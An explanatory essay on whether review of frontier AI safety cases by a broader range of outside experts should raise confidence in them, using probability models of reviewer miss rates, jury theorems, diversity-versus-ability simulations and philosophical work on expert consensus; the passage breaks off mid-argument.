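# Whether the breadth of external scrutiny should count toward accepting an AI risk assessment

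## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier systems, increasingly write down why they think a system is safe enough to train, use in-house or release. People outside the company increasingly examine that reasoning. These reviewers can be few or many, and from one profession or several. The question is whether review by a wider range of experts and affected people gives more reason to believe the developer's conclusion, and how much more.

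In a hypothetical example, two developers each write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for an AI system that might help people break into computer networks. The arguments and evidence match at every step. Three machine-learning evaluators, who measure what models can do, read the first safety case. One such evaluator, a safety engineer and a specialist in network attacks read the second. Neither group reports a serious flaw. Does the second safety case deserve more belief?

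The answer may be yes, because the second group could have noticed more kinds of mistake. But this assumes that the safety engineer was competent, that the attack specialist saw the test logs, and that the group lost nothing by having one evaluator instead of three.

### What the reviewers read

A *risk assessment* is a document that states how likely and how severe the harms from a system are, and gives the evidence. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI firms, developers typically work in two stages. Staff first test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. If it has, they test whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

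A *safety case* goes further and argues, with evidence behind each step, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a safety case four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In the paper's sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of the system causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million. The scope covers a model that anyone with a free online account can use, until later improvements to the model exceed a stated margin.

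The developer writes the safety case, and a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it. A board or regulator then makes the *acceptance decision*, which is whether to rely on the safety case when allowing training, internal use or release. Some regulators both review and decide. *External scrutiny* means examination by people who do not work for the developer. Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases are effective, but Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think they are. They also report the complaint that an adequate safety case is so hard to write and check that the practice gives false assurance.

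A small example helps. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work with an argument about cyberattacks that boils down to something like this:

1. Releasing the system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The system would not give real help to attackers who use known methods, even with its safeguards off.
3. The system poses no risk of new kinds of attack.
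4. If claim 1 stops being true, the company will take the system offline within a day.

Claims 2 and 3 together support claim 1. The evidence for claim 2 is a low score on hacking tasks. Nobody can test a model on kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so claim 3 depends on monitoring after release, and claim 4 covers one part of that monitoring.

A *defeater* is a specific doubt that, if it holds, undermines a step of a safety case. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a developer who claims that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, where the defeater is that there may be unexpected wind shear higher up. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by whether they attack a claim, the evidence or the inference, and the cyber example has all three. A defeater can rebut the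 claim that the system would be switched off within a day, because a company that earns money from it may not do so, whatever the protocol. It can undermine the evidence, because evaluators under pressure may have chosen tasks likely to support the conclusion. It can also undercut the inference, because even if the scores are accurate, attackers who retrain the model on their own data may still get real help from it.

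The case for breadth so far rests only on the intuition that reviewers with different expertise will notice different problems. An evaluator is well placed to spot skewed test tasks, a safety engineer is more likely to ask who would press the off switch, and an attack specialist has some idea what data attackers hold.

It matters because one missed defeater can undermine the whole argument. Under Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues apply, an unresolved defeater leaves its claim and every claim above it unsupported. For a fragment with seven components, they calculate that a reader needs about 99.3% confidence in each component to be 95% confident in the conclusion, since 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. This assumes that the argument needs all seven components and that they can fail independently. Even without independence, the conclusion of such an argument can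 never be more probable than the least probable claim it needs. If reviewers are nearly certain of six components but only 80% confident in the seventh, their confidence in the conclusion can be at most 80%, and another evaluator who rechecks the six will barely change that.

### Credibility, breadth and four things that resemble breadth

*Credibility* is the probability that an assessment's conclusion is right, given what is known about the assessment and its review. It is easily confused with the probability that the conclusion itself often contains. Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and whose record shows that such predictions come true 19 times in 20. The developer's estimate of one in ten million corresponds to the forecast, and credibility corresponds to the 19 in 20. If a board sees a one-in-twenty chance that the analysis is wrong,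 it learns little about the actual danger from the estimate of one in ten million.

*Breadth*, or inclusiveness, is how many of the relevant kinds of knowledge, method and interest the outside reviewers bring as a group. The interests are those of *stakeholders*, the people or groups whom the system may harm or benefit, whether or not they know anything about AI. Adding a marine biologist to a panel on cyberattacks would make the panel more varied but not broader, because marine biology isn't relevant to cyberattacks.

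Breadth is different from the number of reviewers, which is three for both panels in the example. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes an experiment by Kohli in which nine AI judges from seven model families decided how pairs of sentences relate logically. Together, the judges provided about as much information as two independent voters would. This happened because they tended to make the same mistakes, and extra judges add little evidence whenever that is the case. The exact ratio is specific to those models and that task.

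Breadth is also different from *competence*, which is a reviewer's chance of finding a flaw of a given kind if it is there. One person's competence can vary widely between kinds of flaw. The same evaluator may be excellent at noticing that a model saw the test questions in training but very poor at noticing that nobody is responsible for a shutdown procedure. A panel with one weak member from each of five fields is broad but may find no flaws.

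*Independence* is the degree to which reviewers do not share errors with one another or with the developer, and are not swayed by money or pressure. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) names competence, diversity and independence as separate conditions of reliable group judgement. It is about populations of AI agents, but the same distinction applies to people. Three specialists from three fields may be competent and diverse but still lack independence if the developer pays them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that auditors' pay should not depend on the result, but adds that this is not enough, because an auditor may still suspect that the next contract or continued access depends on a favourable finding. Different backgrounds do not guarantee different errors either, because even reviewers with nothing in common can miss the same hard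 problems, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out in its model of AI auditors.

*Access* is what the developer lets a reviewer see and test, from the public text to models, data and staff. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides it into access to the model, information about the model, and time. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits, meant to show how much weight the findings deserve. The levels rise as auditors rely less on the company's word. A very broad panel that has read only the published summary would rank low on this scale.

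### What "other things equal" has to hold fixed

Isolating breadth requires comparing reviews that differ only in their mix of people. The document, the system and its stated use must be the same, as must the number of reviewers, how good each is in their own field, their ties to the developer, what they saw and how long they had.

The broad panel has one evaluator where the narrow panel has three. If evaluators tend to overlook different things, the broad panel is less likely to catch a bad test but gains a chance of catching bad engineering. Adding a new kind of reviewer is therefore a different proposal from replacing an existing reviewer with one. Adding a reviewer makes the group larger and cannot reduce what it is able to find, unless the newcomer takes up the others' time. Replacing a reviewer keeps the group the same size but loses some of what the original reviewer might have caught.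 Because review time is scarce, replacement is usually the realistic option.

In practice, other things are rarely equal. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few people combine skill at drawing out a model's capabilities with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity, so a wider panel may well be less expert. It also favours giving assessors only the minimum information they need, and each additional outsider strengthens the case for giving all of them less. Brundage and colleagues point out that many frontier AI experts hold shares in the companies that need auditing, so excluding them could leave too few auditors, while including them without safeguards creates conflicts of interest. The word "independent" on a report does not show how well this trade-off was managed, because risk-management standards call for independent review but, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*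 (2026), offer little guidance on how to secure it.

There is also a selection problem, because a developer that invites a wide panel may be more careful in every other respect. If so, a good safety record among broadly reviewed systems would be weak evidence about the effect of broad review.

### Three reasons to want a wider review

A wider group of reviewers may find more flaws, and if it finds none, its agreement may be stronger evidence that the assessment is sound. Its involvement may also make the decision fairer to those at risk. Advocates of broad review often offer these three reasons together, but each needs its own evidence.

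Barrett and colleagues argue that a team writing the safety case for its own system is prone to motivated reasoning because it is trying to reach a particular verdict, so finding flaws requires someone to read the case with the opposite aim. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch. A participant credited the discovery partly to the reviewers' lack of any strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. This example is good support for using outsiders but weaker support for using *varied* outsiders, since three people from one profession could also have lacked that wish. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) address variety more directly in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, where they attribute the value of outside review to the wider range of challenges it brings. Their evidence is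 one review by one mixed team of six, with no narrower team for comparison.

The second reason applies to a *clean review*, one that reports no serious flaw. A reviewer's silence is evidence of soundness only to the extent that the reviewer would have reported a flaw if there were one. Three evaluators who say nothing about the shutdown procedure give the board almost no evidence about it, because they would probably have said nothing whether or not it was flawed. A flaw of a kind that no reviewer on the panel can see lies in their *shared blind spot*, and agreement among them is no evidence about whether such a flaw exists. The Frontier Model Forum holds that confidence grows when independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. That is plausible, but the Forum gives no figure, and the gain depends on how much the blind spots overlap.

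Fairness concerns *legitimacy*, meaning whether the people who bear a risk had a fair part in the decision to accept it. Brundage and colleagues observe that the people most affected by frontier systems have little ability to scrutinise or contest the outcomes. This complaint is serious, but answering it does not by itself make a risk estimate more accurate, since both fair and closed processes can accept right or wrong estimates.

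Only flaw-finding and informative agreement bear on credibility. Credibility is easy to confuse with legitimacy in two cases. First, a stakeholder may know something the experts do not, such as how hospital staff use a system, and that contribution counts towards finding flaws just as an expert's would. Second, "safe enough" contains a value judgement. Google DeepMind researchers have written that society, not the company, should decide whether a harm is severe. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues replied that the developer must still state what scale of harm its safety case covers. Once a threshold is set, whether the system meets it is a question of credibility, while who had a say in setting it remains a question of legitimacy.

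### Counting a review once

A review can change the document or a reader's confidence in it. Suppose the attack specialist objects that criminals could retrain the model on their own data. The developer runs new tests with such data and the model still does badly, so claim 2 has better evidence. If a board raises its confidence because of the new tests, and again because a specialist's objection led to them, it has counted one improvement twice.

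Barrett and colleagues leave open whether resolving a defeater only restores the confidence a reader had before anyone raised it, or increases confidence beyond that level. Both can happen. A reader who had never thought of retraining was overconfident before, and the new tests may only justify that earlier confidence. A reader who had worried about retraining all along should end up more confident. The discovery can also lower confidence, because a team that missed one such problem may have missed others.

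An assessor can avoid double counting by judging the amended document on the evidence it now contains, and then asking separately what the review reveals about flaws that remain. The second step depends on who read the final version and had no further objections. The opening example keeps the two documents identical so that any difference in credibility has to come from the readers. Real reviews seldom leave a record good enough to isolate the readers' contribution in this way. Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each defeater that includes who raised it, what expertise they had and how the developer answered. They tried the format on two example systems, which shows that people can fill in the cards but not that the cards improve decisions.

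### What each kind of evidence can show

Outside reviews of AI risk assessments are the most direct evidence on this question. A sound objection shows that a review found something, but when reviewers raise none, nobody yet knows whether there was anything to find. The literature is also young. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on safety cases for AI alignment and notes that none of the listed work had been formally peer reviewed.

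Evidence from older hazardous industries can fill part of the gap, because accidents eventually reveal which assessments were wrong. But hindsight skews this evidence, since people disproportionately go back and study the reviews that failed. Experiments avoid this problem because a researcher can plant errors in a text and count how many each group catches, but a planted error in a short text is very different from a missing premise in a safety case. Studies of public participation can show whether affected people changed a decision and whether they thought it was fair, but researchers would have to measure separately whether the decision became more accurate.

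Philosophers of science have studied the more general problem of when agreement among experts is a sign of truth and when it is a sign of shared training or shared pressure. They can identify the conditions under which a review that finds no flaws should increase confidence in an assessment, but not how often real panels meet those conditions. Probability models make the conditions exact. The modeller stipulates whether a flaw exists and how likely each reviewer is to notice it, then calculates how strongly the lack of reported flaws suggests that there are none. The result is only as good as the stipulated probabilities, which have to come from the other kinds of evidence.

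## Probability models of many and varied reviewers

Suppose a board thinks there is a 30% chance that a safety case contains a serious flaw, and then receives a clean review. How far the board's worry should fall depends on how often the panel would miss a flaw that was really there. Write *p* for the probability of a flaw before the review and *m* for the probability that every reviewer misses it. If reviewers never report a flaw in a sound document, then

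P(flaw | none found) = pm / (pm + 1 − p).

Out of 1,000 safety cases like this one, the board would expect 300 to have a serious flaw. All 700 sound cases would get a clean review, and so would 300 × m of the flawed ones. The formula gives the share of clean reviews that went to flawed cases. If m is 1, the panel could never have found a flaw, and the board should still put the chance of one at 30%. If m is 0, a clean review means the case has no serious flaw.

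### What a clean review leaves

Suppose that serious flaws come in two equally common kinds, and that no safety case has more than one flaw. The kinds are *testing flaws*, such as the model having seen the test questions during training, and *operational flaws*, such as nobody being responsible for the shutdown procedure. Three machine-learning evaluators each catch 80% of testing flaws and no operational flaws, and they miss testing flaws independently of one another.

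All three miss a given testing flaw with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, and they are certain to miss an operational flaw. The average chance of a miss across the two kinds of flaw is 0.504, so about 151 of the 300 flawed safety cases pass review, along with the 700 sound ones. A safety case that passes still has a 17.8% chance of being flawed.

A safety engineer who catches 80% of operational flaws and no testing flaws could replace one evaluator. The two remaining evaluators would together miss 4% of testing flaws and the engineer would miss 20% of operational flaws, so m would fall to 0.12 and the remaining chance of a flaw to 4.9%. If the engineer caught only 10% of operational flaws, m would be 0.47 and the remaining chance would be 16.8%. The table adds a few other panels.

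| Panel | Chance of missing a flaw (m) | Chance of a flaw after a clean review |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewers | 1 | 30% |
| One evaluator | 0.6 | 20.5% |
| Three evaluators | 0.504 | 17.8% |
| Unlimited evaluators | 0.5 | 17.6% |
| Two evaluators and an engineer who catches 10% | 0.47 | 16.8% |
| Three generalists who each catch 40% of both kinds | 0.216 | 8.5% |
| Two evaluators and an engineer who catches 80% | 0.12 | 4.9% |
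| Three evaluators and an engineer who catches 80% | 0.104 | 4.3% |

A single evaluator provides most of the benefit that any number of evaluators could. Extra evaluators can only remove the few testing flaws that the others missed, and no number of them can bring the board's figure below 17.6%, because none of them can detect operational flaws.

This is also why replacing the third evaluator loses so little coverage of testing flaws. The third evaluator adds only 3.2 percentage points, so replacing that person with an engineer who catches more than 3.2% of operational flaws improves the panel. The argument for breadth is this strong only because the evaluators are excellent. If each caught only 30% of testing flaws, the third would add 14.7 percentage points, and replacing that person with the weak engineer would make the panel worse.

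The value of a broader panel also depends on how common each kind of flaw is. If only one serious flaw in fifty were operational, replacing the third evaluator with even the good engineer would make the panel worse. Operational flaws have to make up about 4% of all serious flaws before the replacement improves it. So a board needs some idea of which kinds of flaws such documents usually have before it can tell whether a panel should be broader.

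The three generalists are interchangeable, yet they do much better than three specialists from one field. The risk falls when the panel members can, between them, see every kind of flaw. A panel can achieve this by hiring people from different fields or people with wide training.

The model optimistically assumes that evaluators' misses are independent. If all three evaluators catch exactly the same 80% of testing flaws, together they catch no more than one would alone, and they leave 20.5%. The panel with the good engineer then leaves 7.9%. Overlap therefore makes a clean review from either panel less reassuring, but it also means that replacing one of the overlapping evaluators loses no coverage.

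A reviewer's catch rate can depend as much on access and independence as on competence, because it must be the chance that the reviewer finds a flaw *and* reports it, given what the developer let them see. A talented engineer who has read only a public summary may have a catch rate of 10%. An engineer who notices 80% of operational flaws but keeps quiet about half of them, for fear of losing the next contract, has a catch rate of 40%, which raises the remaining chance of a flaw from 4.9% to 12.1%.

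The board will also overrate any panel if its calculation leaves out a kind of flaw. Suppose that a tenth of serious flaws are of a kind that neither evaluators nor engineers can see, with the rest split equally as before. The panel with the good engineer then leaves an 8.2% chance of a serious flaw, but a board that had not thought of this third kind would calculate 4.9%. Even unlimited evaluators and engineers would leave a 4.1% chance.

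Real reviewers do raise false alarms. If they raise them equally often against sound and flawed documents, the formula still holds, because false alarms remove the same share of clean reviews from both groups. But false alarms also make clean reviews rare, and a board that hears many bad objections may start to dismiss good ones.

### Votes and common causes

In the model above, one reviewer who notices a problem is enough. Some panels instead vote on whether the system is safe enough. The classic result about votes is the Condorcet jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a group decides by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives two conditions: every voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and whether one voter is right is statistically independent of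 whether the others are. Under these conditions, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time and a majority of nine 90.1%. When each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of nine 26.7%.

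Voting can also remove the benefit of breadth. Suppose the panel of two evaluators and a good engineer rejects a safety case only if at least two members have found a flaw. Only the engineer can see an operational flaw, so the engineer is always outvoted on it. A testing flaw leads to rejection only if both evaluators catch it. When this panel accepts a safety case, the remaining chance of a flaw is 22.6%, compared with 19.1% for three evaluators voting under the same rule, so the broader panel now does worse. The example assumes that members vote on what they found themselves and never persuade each other, which is too pessimistic for a panel that talks. Even so, a count of approving and disapproving reviewers poorly summarizes what a mixed panel knows.

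Condorcet's independence condition is hard to meet even when reviewers never speak to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that although a secret ballot prevents one vote from influencing another, the votes can still have common causes. Voters may have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or sat in the same hot and noisy room. If one voter is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

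For example, suppose the evidence is sound in five cases out of six, and each reviewer is then right 80% of the time. In the sixth case the evidence is misleading, and each reviewer is right only 20% of the time. On average each reviewer is right 70% of the time, as before. The majority of a panel of three is now right 76.4% of the time, and the majority of a panel of nine 82.0%. However large the panel grows, it can't do better than 83.3%, because a large panel is almost always wrong when the evidence is misleading.

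One way to repair the theorem is to hold the common causes fixed. If we already know that the evidence is misleading, one reviewer's error doesn't make another's more likely, so independence is plausible again. But the theorem then requires each reviewer to be right more often than not even when the evidence is misleading, which is when people tend to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It resolves the tension with a weaker condition, under which voters' competence exceeds one half by any given margin at least as often as it falls short by that margin. The example with misleading evidence meets this condition, and its majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, but not infallible. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) also rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible, and attributes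 it to premises that nobody can justify.

Breadth can reduce some common causes of error. An engineer and an evaluator have less training in common than two evaluators do, so they are less likely to make the same mistake for the same reason. But every reviewer of a safety case reads a document the developer wrote, based on tests the developer chose. If the test results are misleading, a panel from ten professions may be as wrong as a panel from one, unless some of its members can run their own tests.

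### How many reviewers a panel is worth

When reviewers each estimate a quantity, such as the yearly probability of an accident, a simple formula shows what correlated errors cost. If n reviewers are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of r, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent reviewers. This is the *effective number* of reviewers. It follows from the variance of an average. If each estimate has variance v, the average of n independent estimates has variance v/n, while correlation raises this to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

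With r at 0.3, ten reviewers count as 2.7 independent reviewers, and a hundred count as just under 3.3. The effective count cannot exceed 1/r, which here is about 3.3. With r at 0.1, five reviewers count as 3.6, more than any number of reviewers would at 0.3. In Kohli's experiment, nine AI judges gave about as much information as two independent voters, which under this formula would mean an average correlation of about 0.44.

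This is a good argument for preferring varied reviewers to numerous ones, provided that variety lowers r. The formula doesn't show that it does, so someone has to measure how often reviewers from different fields err together.

The assumption of equal accuracy also matters. If two reviewers have independent errors of typically one percentage point, their average has a typical error of 0.71 points. Adding a third independent reviewer with a typical error of three points raises this to 1.11 points. If the panel knew how unreliable each reviewer was, it could weight their estimates ideally, but this would reduce the typical error only from 0.71 to 0.69 points. An independent but inaccurate reviewer therefore adds almost nothing at best, and makes the average less accurate if everyone counts equally.

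Reviewers' judgments can also have a low average correlation and still overlap completely on one subject. Reviewers may disagree about how well a model scores on hacking tasks while all assuming that attackers cannot retrain it. If that assumption is wrong, they are all wrong, and the effective number overstates how much their agreement is worth on the point that matters.

### When a different estimate helps

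The *diversity prediction identity* is another piece of algebra that people use to argue for variety. For any set of numerical estimates,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates.

Suppose three reviewers put the chance of an accident at 2%, 4% and 12%, and the true chance is 5%. Their average is 6%, which has a squared error of 1. The individual squared errors are 9, 1 and 49, which average 19.7. The estimates lie 4, 2 and 6 points from their average, which gives a variance of 18.7. Subtracting the variance from the average individual squared error gives 1, the squared error of the average, which matches the identity.

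Because variance appears with a minus sign, more varied estimates would give a better average if the average individual error stayed the same. In practice, adding a reviewer changes both terms. If a fourth reviewer says 30%, the variance rises from 18.7 to 122, but the average squared error rises from 19.7 to 171. The group's estimate moves from 6% to 12%, and its squared error rises from 1 to 49.

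A fourth reviewer who repeats the existing estimate of 2% makes the group less varied, lowering the variance to 17, but brings the average to exactly 5%. In this example, any fourth estimate below 6% improves the average and any above 6% worsens it. A newcomer helps by moving the average towards the truth without overshooting it by too much. How much the newcomer differs from the others doesn't determine which way the average moves.

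The identity still helps explain why a group's average can beat most of its members, as it does here. But it holds for every possible group, so it can't be evidence for one way of choosing a group. Checking it also requires the true value, which is unknown for most of the risks AI safety cases cover.

### Whether diversity beats ability

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, made the bolder claim that a randomly chosen group can beat a group of the best individuals. Their main evidence is a computer simulation of a search around a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver has three step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checks the positions that many steps ahead, moves if it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its three steps leads to one. In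 a group, each solver starts where the previous one stopped, and the search ends when no member can find a higher value.

Hong and Page ranked all the possible solvers by how well they did alone and compared the ten best with ten chosen at random. Averaged over 50 trials, the random groups scored 94.53 and the best groups 92.56. When steps could be up to 20 long, the scores were 96.08 and 93.52. They attribute this to the best solvers resembling one another and so getting stuck in the same places, while a random group has a wider variety of steps to try.

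The solvers' similar ability limits how much this result can show about people. In the run that Hong and Page describe as representative, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3, so choosing solvers at random gave up almost no ability. The gap between a specialist and a beginner reading a safety case is surely much larger.

Hong and Page also prove that, for some sufficiently large group sizes, a random group beats the group of top performers with probability one. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the highest value, that wherever one solver gets stuck below that value another can make progress, and that one solver is better than all the rest.

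The mathematician Thompson (2014) objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It needs the assumption that no two positions have the same value. With that assumption, the premises already imply that all the solvers together always succeed and that copies of the best solver sometimes fail.

Thompson illustrates the proof with six solvers and a die, where each throw picks one solver. Fifty throws will very probably pick every solver at least once. Ten thousand throws will very probably pick the best solver at least fifty times, so the "top fifty" are fifty copies of that solver. The fifty random picks do better than the top fifty because they include the best solver and all the others. Real reviewers don't come in unlimited identical copies, so the theorem has no bearing on how to choose a panel.

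Thompson also reran the simulation. Groups with the highest possible diversity, on Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson concluded that the random groups did well because of randomness, which often improves algorithms, and that "diversity" was just a label.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reject this last point. They too reproduced the basic result, with groups of nine random solvers beating the nine best on 97.6% of 1,000 random rings. But when they built groups to include as many different step lengths as possible, these groups did better than random ones. Hong and Page's measure compares solvers' lists position by position, so it doesn't track how many different step lengths the group has in total. On this account, coverage explains the result, as it does in the flaw-finding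 model, where a panel improves when a new member can see a kind of flaw that the others can't.

Grim and colleagues then show where the result fails. On a purely random ring, the "best" solvers are merely lucky, because doing well on one ring does not predict doing well on the next. Real experts do well on new problems of a familiar type, so the researchers modelled this by smoothing the ring to give neighbouring positions similar values. Some solvers then did well on ring after ring, and groups of the best performers overtook random groups once the smoothing passed a fairly low level. The advantage was small but consistent (0.760 against 0.756 at one setting). Random groups regained the lead when solvers could use a much larger range of step lengths, because a few top performers then covered less of that range. Increasing the group size also favoured random selection over choosing the best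 performers.

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) are more sceptical of the model as a whole. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, they found that nearly half of the random groups in the original set-up had all twelve step lengths between them. Such a group tries everything, which reviewers of a long safety case cannot do with a few weeks and limited access.

In *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving* (2021), Reijula and Kuorikoski added a rising "stairway" to the ring, which a solver can climb only with the right steps, so that ability could help. Groups chosen for ability did better when they were small and the stairway needed few different steps, while diverse groups did slightly better when they were large and the stairway needed many. In another of Hong and Page's models, where a problem is a string of yes-or-no choices, they found no systematic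 advantage for random groups. Reijula and Kuorikoski still think it likely that varied thinking helps groups, but they object that these models don't reliably show when it makes up for a loss of ability.

For outside review, this suggests that a small panel with a narrow task should consist mostly of the best people for that task. A mixed panel is easier to justify when the document draws on many kinds of knowledge and the panel is large enough to cover them.

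All these simulations also make teamwork unrealistically easy. Every solver can see that a new position is higher, so the group never rejects an improvement. Reviewers often can't tell whether a colleague's objection is sound. If two evaluators don't understand why the engineer is worried about the shutdown procedure, they may drop the point from the joint report, and the panel loses the benefit of including the engineer.

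### Agreement that only repeats

In the models so far, each reviewer has looked at the evidence. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers what a layperson should make of agreement among experts who may not have done so. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand followers give no more reason to believe the guru than one does. Likewise, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds nothing if all four are passing on the same story uncritically.

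A reviewer's agreement with a claim is evidence for it only if the reviewer is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A perfectly obedient follower agrees with the guru whether the claim is true or false. If a board already knows what the guru thinks, the follower's agreement should not change its confidence in the claim.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but denies that opinions must be independent to add weight. Coady argues that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing, and defends a qualified version of going by the numbers. Jennifer Lackey responds to the same line of thought by pointing out that people who rely on someone's word may have checked that person's reliability. Their agreement can then carry weight even though they have not examined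 the original question.

A small calculation supports this reply. Suppose one reviewer reports no flaw in a safety case. The board thinks the reviewer was equally likely to have been careful, catching 80% of flaws, or careless, catching none. If the board initially put the chance of a flaw at 30%, the report lowers it to 20.5%.

A second person then endorses the report without reading the safety case. If this person endorses everything, the chance of a flaw stays at 20.5%, as Goldman would expect. But if this person looks into how the reviewer worked, and endorses 90% of careful reviewers and 30% of careless ones, the endorsement lowers the chance to 14.6%. So endorsements without first-hand knowledge can be evidence about the reviewer, but they can never reveal a flaw that even a careful reviewer would have missed.

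People who have their own evidence can also come to depend on each other's judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes an *information cascade* among investors. Nearly all of them have private information that Nissan shares are better than GM shares, but the first to act has the opposite information and buys GM. The second investor sees this, doubts their own information and buys GM too. The third sees two purchases and does the same. Soon everyone is buying GM, and the information that most of them held is never revealed. Coady uses work on such cascades to show what is right in Goldman's view.

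A review panel whose members report one after another could go wrong in the same way, especially if a well-known expert speaks first. Having everyone write down their findings before any discussion would prevent this and take little effort.

Deference is a particular concern for a mixed panel. A safety engineer who can't judge the statistics in a test report will probably take the two evaluators' word for them, and the evaluators will take the engineer's word on the shutdown procedure. When all three sign a statement that the safety case is sound, each appears to have confirmed every step, but only the engineer has checked the shutdown procedure. The statement would be more informative if it recorded who had checked which step.

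## When agreement among varied experts is a sign of truth

An outsider who hears that experts agree usually can't look up how often each of them catches mistakes, but does know roughly who agrees, who pays them and where they trained. Philosophers of science have asked how much anyone can infer from these facts. They typically consider a research community that has argued about a theory for decades, which is very different from a panel with a few weeks to read one document.

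### Ruling out other explanations

Tucker (2003), in *The epistemic significance of consensus*, treats agreement among experts as something that needs explaining. One explanation, which Tucker calls the *knowledge hypothesis*, is that the experts share knowledge. Others are that someone threatened them, that they profit from the same conclusion, or that they share a prejudice. Agreement is a fallible sign of knowledge when the knowledge hypothesis explains it better than any rival.

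To see how variety helps, suppose every researcher who has studied a drug works for its manufacturer, and they all call it safe. There is an 80% chance they would all say this if they knew the drug was safe, and the same chance if they didn't know but wanted to protect their employer. Because the chances are equal, their agreement is no evidence that they know.

Now suppose that half of them work for public hospitals and have no reason to protect the company. If the hospital researchers don't know whether the drug is safe, there is only a 10% chance that they would all call it safe anyway. The chance that both halves call it safe without knowing is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%. If the chance that they all call it safe when they do know is still 80%, agreement is ten times as likely when they know as when they don't.

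Tucker argues that this gap tends to widen when an agreement is *uncoerced*, *uniquely heterogeneous* and *large*. Soviet biologists' agreement on Lysenko's theory of adaptation was coerced, because scientists who rejected the theory risked the Gulag. Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, explains the second condition with Tucker's analogy of a controlled experiment. If the members of a test group share nothing except the treatment, the treatment probably caused any effect they have in common. Similarly, if experts share no employer, ideology or interest, knowledge is the most likely cause of their agreement.

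The word "uniquely" adds a comparison with the dissenters. In a passage from Tucker's later book that Godfrey (2025) quotes in *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus*, the people who agree must differ enough to rule out a common bias, while the dissenters must be similar enough for a bias to explain their dissent. For example, people who accept evolution include non-believers and members of many faiths. Creationists are biblical fundamentalists, nearly all of them American Protestants, so a particular reading of Genesis explains their view well. Applying this test to a safety case would mean checking whether the only people who object share a possible source of bias, such as working for a competitor.

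The word has other readings. Miller takes it to mean that no subgroup shares a property that could otherwise explain why its members agree. In a review of Tucker's *Our Knowledge of the Past*, it describes the single judgement that the group reaches.

The size of the group matters because a small one can easily share a hidden influence. Tucker imagines four scientists who agree about a narrow problem and turn out to be a professor, her assistant, her former student and a junior colleague who needs her vote for tenure. Hundreds of people spread across places, institutions and professions are usually enough to rule out such an influence. If only a handful of experts understand a subject, Tucker thinks they may well know the truth, but an outsider can't tell that from their agreement and has to follow their reasoning instead.

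### Accidental agreement

The philosopher Miriam Solomon denies that variety makes a mistaken consensus unlikely, because different people can make the same mistake for different reasons. Miller supports this with the history of stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, scientists agreed that excess acid caused ulcers, although a few correctly blamed bacteria. Several largely separate influences favoured the wrong answer. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory in 1954. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies profited from patients who needed medicine against acid for years, and would have earned less from a single course of antibiotics.

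Other philosophers explain the case differently. Thagard holds that the bacterial theory was not coherent enough as an explanation until the mid-1980s, and Zollman blames a combination of extreme views and fast communication. So the case is good evidence that separate influences *can* favor the same conclusion, but weaker evidence that they produced this consensus.

Tucker replies to Solomon that many biases are very unlikely to converge. If each of several groups agrees with some probability below one, multiplying the probabilities soon gives a tiny number. Miller objects that this number is the chance of unanimous agreement, which is rare even when people know the truth. If each of 100 people independently has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, there is only a 0.6% chance that all of them accept it, but a 98.9% chance that at least 90 do.

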